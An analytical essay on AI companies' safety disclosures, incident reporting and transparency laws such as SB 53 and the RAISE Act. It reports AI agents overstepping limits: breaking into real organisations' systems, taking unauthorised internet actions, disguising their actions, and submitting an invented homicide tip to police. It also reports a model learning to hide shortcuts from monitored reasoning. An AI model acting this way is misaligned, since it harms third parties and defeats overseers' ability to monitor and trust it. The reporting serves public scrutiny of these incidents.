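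OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They could cover only 26 June to 13 July, although the company had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The last question became more pressing when California alleged that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

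OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general terms of the investigation. To protect themselves, the investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. In one place, they noted that OpenAI had removed details of how the unreleased model was trained. OpenAI also published its own report, which the investigators did not see beforehand and did not verify.

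According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the planned fixes address that cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that narrower investigations can give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was narrow. It is strong evidence of what the agents did in July, but not of how well OpenAI manages its agents.

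### Anthropic's reports about itself

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic started to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. At least two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so the public might never have learned of them without Anthropic's search.

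The report contained both facts and an interpretation that favoured the company. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. But six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged that the models had been misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5.

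The first report was also incomplete. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed another batch, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found that batch in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, so the investigation improved Anthropic's own account before METR had published anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other incidents as serious as the first four.

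METR's investigation of Anthropic was supposed to be broader than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), some members of Congress complained that Anthropic had refused to provide information they had requested about the three incidents then known. They were troubled that the earliest of these, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident had gone unnoticed even longer. The members also asked the company to commit to publishing METR's findings in full, but a letter, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer.

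Anthropic does not control every report about its models. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic acknowledged the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The false police tip

Anthropic's report of 9 October covered less serious misbehaviour, such as working around restrictions to reach paid data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on random web pages when it found a police form for tips about an unsolved murder. It submitted an invented tip, claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude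 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October. The police learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it and nine days after Anthropic found it. In July, Anthropic had notified the organisations affected by the first three break-ins within three days of discovering them.

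The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little practical harm because the police website had marked it as spam and not forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police identified themselves on the day the report came out. They had found the submission in their own records, which gave outsiders independent confirmation of that part of Anthropic's account. Outsiders could not get such confirmation for the cases where the organisations stayed anonymous.

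The case also shows that a company's public findings depend on what it considers serious. In September, Anthropic announced that its scan of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as bad as the four break-ins. The discovery of the false tip less than three weeks later did not contradict this, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious, but it showed that the announcement had not ruled out other problems.

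### Google's training error

Companies sometimes publish evidence that makes their own safety claims harder to trust. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, during one training run, it had accidentally included this written reasoning when penalizing the model for taking shortcuts.

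Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% as the model learned to talk less about them, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone might have looked like an improvement. Google gave this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Google deserves credit for publishing this, because outsiders would have had almost no chance of discovering it. Customers cannot inspect a training run, and they usually see only a summary of a model's reasoning, if they see it at all. The disclosure also gives readers a reason for caution when a company says it searched its model's reasoning and found no sign of cheating, because training may have taught the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning. The same caution applies to METR's findings about the agents' motives at OpenAI, which relied heavily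 on written reasoning.

### Research that companies hold back

Companies sometimes release a model before its safety documents, or without them. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the launch had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying the model was not among the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Both explanations were plausible, but the companies had decided for themselves what counted as "experimental" and "frontier".

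Outsiders find it harder to detect unpublished research. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Current and former researchers said the changes included a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Some said DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. One said it had blocked a paper about security flaws in ChatGPT. DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the laboratory denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

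*Wired* reported in December 2025 that, according to four people, OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the negative effects of AI. It also reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

Both reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot read the unpublished papers, so they cannot rule out that a laboratory rejected them simply because the work was weak. But several people from inside each company described the same tendency, and both companies have an obvious commercial reason for it.

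Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published result is accurate. Suppose a company's new model is no safer than its old one, and the company runs 20 independent tests comparing them. If each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could then publish only the successful test. A reader could find nothing wrong with the method, and might even reproduce the result, but would need to know about the other 19 tests to spot the problem.

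### When secrecy protects the public

Sometimes a company has a much better reason to withhold research. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods. The companies had informed the US government first. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and said that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

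Publishing the methods now could help criminals and hostile governments attack systems before their owners replace the vulnerable algorithms, which could take years because so many devices and services use them. Security researchers have long handled smaller flaws in a similar way. They tell whoever can fix the flaw, wait a limited time, often 90 days, and then publish the details.

But the announcement also made the companies' models look extremely capable, and most outsiders cannot check it. However, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. A government agency with the necessary expertise can examine secret evidence and tell the public whether a claim is true. Usually nobody can do the same when a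 company withholds a list of training data or an embarrassing paper.

Secrecy about a weakness can also fail. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses independently of each other. If a third group also finds them, people who still depend on the old algorithms may be the last to learn which ones are unsafe.

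## Laws that require AI companies to publish

Most of the safety frameworks and system cards that AI companies publish began as voluntary documents, which a company could shorten or drop whenever it liked. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require leading developers to publish some of this material, and New York's RAISE Act soon will too. These laws require much less detail than a researcher would want. But the two state laws make it illegal for a developer to mislead people about some of the worst risks from its models, even if no investor or customer loses money.

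### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a much stricter bill. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version borrows most of its wording from SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

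The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not change these dates.

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories score slightly higher than other companies on the transparency index by Wan and colleagues.

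The two state laws apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m in the previous year | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk |
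| What must be public? | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to an authority? | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Technical documents on request; under the code, the full framework and model reports |
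| What can the company leave out of public documents? | Trade secrets, and details that threaten security or public safety | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| How fast must it report incidents? | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
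| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

### What companies have to write

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

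When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic details such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

The law requires only summaries, so a company can comply without publishing enough for an outsider to repeat a test. A company that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The heading "[Appendix redacted]" would not be enough on its own. The five-year rule may matter more than the description, because investigators could later compare the published version with the full text.

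Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Customers cannot test these models, so this is one of the law's more valuable requirements. But the public does not receive the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

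New York's law differs from SB 53 in a few ways that could become important. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. In New York, a company must get the state's agreement to any alternative schedule for its internal-use summaries. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator, paid for by developers, that can write new rules, including further publication requirements.

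Large developers must file a statement with that office every two years. A private company such as OpenAI will have to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A listed company has to name only owners of at least 50%, probably because securities filings already identify smaller owners. The law requires the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed, but does not make clear whether the public will see the owners' names.

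Of the three laws, only the AI Act covers training data. It requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data, using the Commission's template. Under the template, larger companies list the top 10% of the domain names they collected web data from, ranked by the amount of content taken. This would help a newspaper find out whether a company had used its site, but an author still could not look up a particular book. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data.

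Most of the safety information the EU requires goes to the Commission's AI Office. Under the code, a developer sends the office a full framework and a report on each model, but it has to publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outsider may therefore learn more from a Californian report than from the longer European one.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

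The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The laws define this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

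The last category applies, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The break-in at Hugging Face might fit this last category, since some of OpenAI's agents disguised their actions and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI itself would first have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot easily learn what it decided, because incident reports are confidential. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police almost certainly did not qualify.

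California's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. The summaries will not name the companies, so they could show whether developers are reporting anything at all, but not which developers had an incident and did not disclose it publicly.

The companies' deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Neither law would have helped much with the break-ins that Anthropic failed to notice for months.

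### Publishing a policy, following it and telling the truth

Suppose a large developer plans to have outsiders test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Under SB 53, the developer breaks the duty to publish if it never publishes a framework. If the framework promises the test but the developer skips it, the developer breaks the duty to follow its own framework, even if it never mentions the test again. If it then writes in a system card that outsiders tested the model, it also breaks the ban on false statements. The RAISE Act has the same three duties.

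This ban fills part of a gap in securities law. It covers any materially false or misleading statement by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break the law.

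A company can defend a false statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely but carelessly says that a model passed a test when it did not could therefore put the company in breach, whereas investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to prove at least recklessness.

The bans have large gaps. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for suicidal teenagers would probably fall outside them because it does not concern a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty sections of both laws mention only large developers.

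Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The Act has no general ban on false public statements about a model's risks, though EU consumer law might cover some of them. A signatory to the code of practice that ignores its own safety framework breaks the code, but not necessarily the Act. The Commission could then ask it to prove that it complies with the Act in another way.

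### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Many companies had safety frameworks before laws required them. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had approaches similar to its own. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Having two documents makes it harder for readers to tell which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce.

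The best-known accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its duty under the law to follow its own framework. The group also accused OpenAI of making misleading statements about its compliance.

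OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were required only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with SB 53. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had used indirect tests.

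California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating, and no public action on the complaint is known, so nobody with the power to decide has said who was right. OpenAI's interpretation may reflect what its staff had always meant, but it explained this publicly only when it released a model that the stricter reading would have covered. It could have clarified the framework first, and SB 53 would then have required it to publish a justification for any material change. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's system card, which let them compare the two.

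No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI deals with similar conduct, and *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of both misleading and endangering the public. But the front page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state base a claim on violations of other laws.

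The state had good reasons to use the older laws. They cover misleading statements and dangers far less severe than a catastrophe, and they let a judge order OpenAI to change its testing, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. The European Commission has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but has not announced any fine.

### Employees who know a report is false

An outsider can check whether a company has posted a framework on its website, but often only an employee can tell whether the company followed it, and employees may have a lot to lose by speaking out. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

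SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also bans contracts that prevent these protected reports. It does not protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

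These new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see a falsified test result may not qualify. That engineer can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but may have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The new protections also exclude outside testers, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

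A covered employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the person who made the report every month. They must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, but not share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

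The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law partly makes up for this by protecting employees, former employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety. EU whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and in some cases it protects people who go public. It is unclear how much the EU law would help someone working in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

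In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. Remedies would include getting their jobs back and double back pay. The bill appears to be still pending.

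### Cost, secrets and self-written standards

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes objections to the bill from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. The groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also thought the 15-day deadline was too rigid, because a company might not know all the facts by then.

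The cost argument is weak for the companies that can be fined. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also bases the size of a fine on how serious the violation was, so a minor error should cost much less than the maximum. A better objection is that the revenue threshold could exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The business groups cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how much a small developer can do.

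They also argued that secrets would leak. The state will hold summaries of the risks from unreleased models, which would interest criminals and foreign governments, and even a description of a redaction may reveal sensitive information. To address this, the law restricts who can read the summaries. xAI raised a similar objection in December 2025, when it sued California over the separate training-data law, arguing that it would have to disclose trade secrets. A federal judge declined to suspend that law while the case continued.

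In support of disclosure, the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto pointed to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. Anthropic argued in its letter that companies under competitive pressure might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes if the law did not require them.

Critics on the other side object that companies still write their own standards. The Assembly committee acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer that promised to commission an outside test before every release and skipped it once could be fined, while one that promised only to "consider" outside tests and never commissioned any could not, even though it did less testing. This gives developers a reason to make weaker promises.

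I think this is the most serious weakness of the state laws.

Requiring companies to publish changes to their frameworks gives some protection, because a company that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million, but legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million before the final vote.

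### Could Congress override the state laws?

Companies also complain that they may have to follow different rules in each state. California and New York have reduced the problem by using nearly identical definitions. Both also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has approved as at least equivalent, but no such federal law exists yet. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

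Congress could override both laws, and several proposals would do so at least in part. A bipartisan House draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, two of the legislators behind that draft, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency and incident reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would also require independent audits, a requirement California had dropped.

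Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals appears to have passed. Any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

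## Does disclosure change what companies do?

California and New York let developers write their own safety standards, so the states' laws will make AI safer mainly if publication changes what the companies do. Researchers have studied that question for much longer in restaurants, mines and water companies than in AI, with mixed results.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied what they call targeted transparency, in which a government makes organisations publish specific facts, hoping this will change people's choices and so push the organisations towards a public goal. This works only if people receive the information, understand it and act on it, and the organisation notices and responds as the government intended.

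Disclosure can fail at each of these steps. People may never see the information, see it only after they have decided, or misread it. Even if they understand it, they may have no better option, or no reason to care because the harm falls on someone else. The organisation may not be able to tell why its customers left, or may find it cheaper to improve its score than its conduct. Fung, Graham and Weil found that disclosure works best when the facts are "embedded" in people's existing routines, such as looking at a restaurant's window before going in.

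Disclosure loses part of its audience at each step between seeing and acting, and these losses multiply. If 10% of customers see a warning, half of those understand it and a fifth of those act on it, the company loses 1% of its customers and may not notice. Disclosure can still change what the company does if the few who act are powerful, such as a large investor or the engineers it most wants to keep.

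### Restaurant grades and conflict minerals

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card to display in the window, showing the grade of A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection. Cities within the county adopted the scheme at different times, and some made display voluntary. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, uses these differences, along with inspection scores, sales-tax records and hospital admissions.

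Disclosure seemed to have worked at every step. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result in 2019 with better data and cast doubt on it. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, or just above it, which suggests that inspectors were rounding up. There is still good evidence that customers responded to the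 cards, but much weaker evidence that fewer of them fell ill.

A rule on "conflict minerals" had worse results. In 2010 Congress required listed companies that use tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold to investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, and to report to the SEC. Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups. When the first reports arrived in 2014, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about two-thirds of the companies could not tell where their minerals came from.

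Many buyers had already stopped buying from the region, which was easier than tracing a supply chain. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) compared births near the affected mines with births elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimated that the law raised the probability of an infant dying near those mines by at least 143%, probably because families lost the income that paid for food and medical care. Congo's government also suspended mining in the area for about six months from September 2010, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the American law caused. But companies clearly responded to the rule, though not in the way Congress had intended.

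### The general case against disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure mostly fails and that better drafting won't fix it. They are writing about disclosure intended to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complex decisions, such as choosing a mortgage. Most people don't want to become experts in mortgages. The documents are too long, and even if each were short, people would still face hundreds of them. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government almost nothing and offends nobody.

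The evidence on whether people read disclosures supports the critics. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Few people are likely to read all 94 pages of Anthropic's risk factors.

But disclosure can work even if the public never reads it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts mail an annual quality report to every customer. Those suppliers reduced their violations of drinking-water standards by 30% to 44%. Customers could not switch suppliers, so the pressure must have come from complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment.

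The 2010 law that produced the conflict-minerals rule also required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their SEC filings, which is a closer parallel to the AI companies. The government already published those records online, but executives now had to put them in front of their investors. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, and found that safety citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by about 0.9%. This is the best evidence that putting safety information in a securities filing can change conduct, though mines also have government inspectors and agreed ways to count injuries, which AI developers lack.

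### Where the chain breaks for AI

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues tests fairly directly whether companies respond to outside scrutiny. In 2023 its researchers scored companies on what they had already published. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and the average score rose sharply. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to this request. Companies scored in both years disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators each, and some set up internal processes for disclosure. In 2025, fewer companies submitted reports and scores fell.

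Asking companies to disclose information worked at least once, but it did not create a lasting habit. In 2025, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask questions that individual users would not.

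The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) resembles the restaurant cards more closely because it grades companies on safety rather than openness, although developers don't have to show users their grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. If the index ranked the same companies both times, xAI's fall alone would account for one of the two places Meta gained. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed bans on military uses since 2024. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's objection that the grading penalises companies that release their models' weights, which let customers add their own safety controls.

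AI disclosures are also harder to understand than hygiene disclosures were, even for the developers. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have not settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. If the company cannot interpret a result, publishing it will not help customers much.

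Many people who do understand have little reason to act. A bank that uses Claude to write code gets the whole benefit but bears only a tiny part of the risk of a catastrophe. Some investors, such as index funds, cannot act at all because they buy whatever joins the index. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports an estimate that by the end of the year such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered.

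### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to continue training or deploying a model that had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards until those safeguards were in place. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the safeguards already in place. But Anthropic had committed to protecting more capable models with security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing their weights, and it now only recommends this. The new version also adds the risk reports described earlier and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding public goals.

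Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that some safeguards needed for future models might be impossible without government help.

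*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes another of the company's arguments. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is the same problem as with the restaurants that scored exactly 90. People who control a measurement are tempted to skew it when the result has consequences, and Anthropic decided for itself whether its models had crossed a threshold.

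Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry and perhaps brought in regulators. A risk report that admits the danger is too high and then justifies releasing the model anyway would probably get much less attention. They also fear that other developers will weaken their policies without adding anything in return. Even so, they became more positive about the change, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and would rather it admitted this.

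Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, objected that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots can do now.

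A footnote to the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened the exception. All of this was public, but many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Customers do not seem to have punished the company. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the change, so any business it lost was too small to show in the total. The change may matter more in future. Anthropic had promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if it reached one of the old policy's thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Version 3.0 replaced this with a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Eight months later,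 Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach the new version's threshold for such research. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so the exact terms have since changed.

### A statement and a share price

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control. The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

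The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want AI built as fast as possible signed alongside safety researchers. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded xAI, a competitor.

The charge about racing is the strongest, because Anthropic's prospectus supports it. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the February change and explained its reasons in a long public post. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, but a company can back one bill and try to weaken another.

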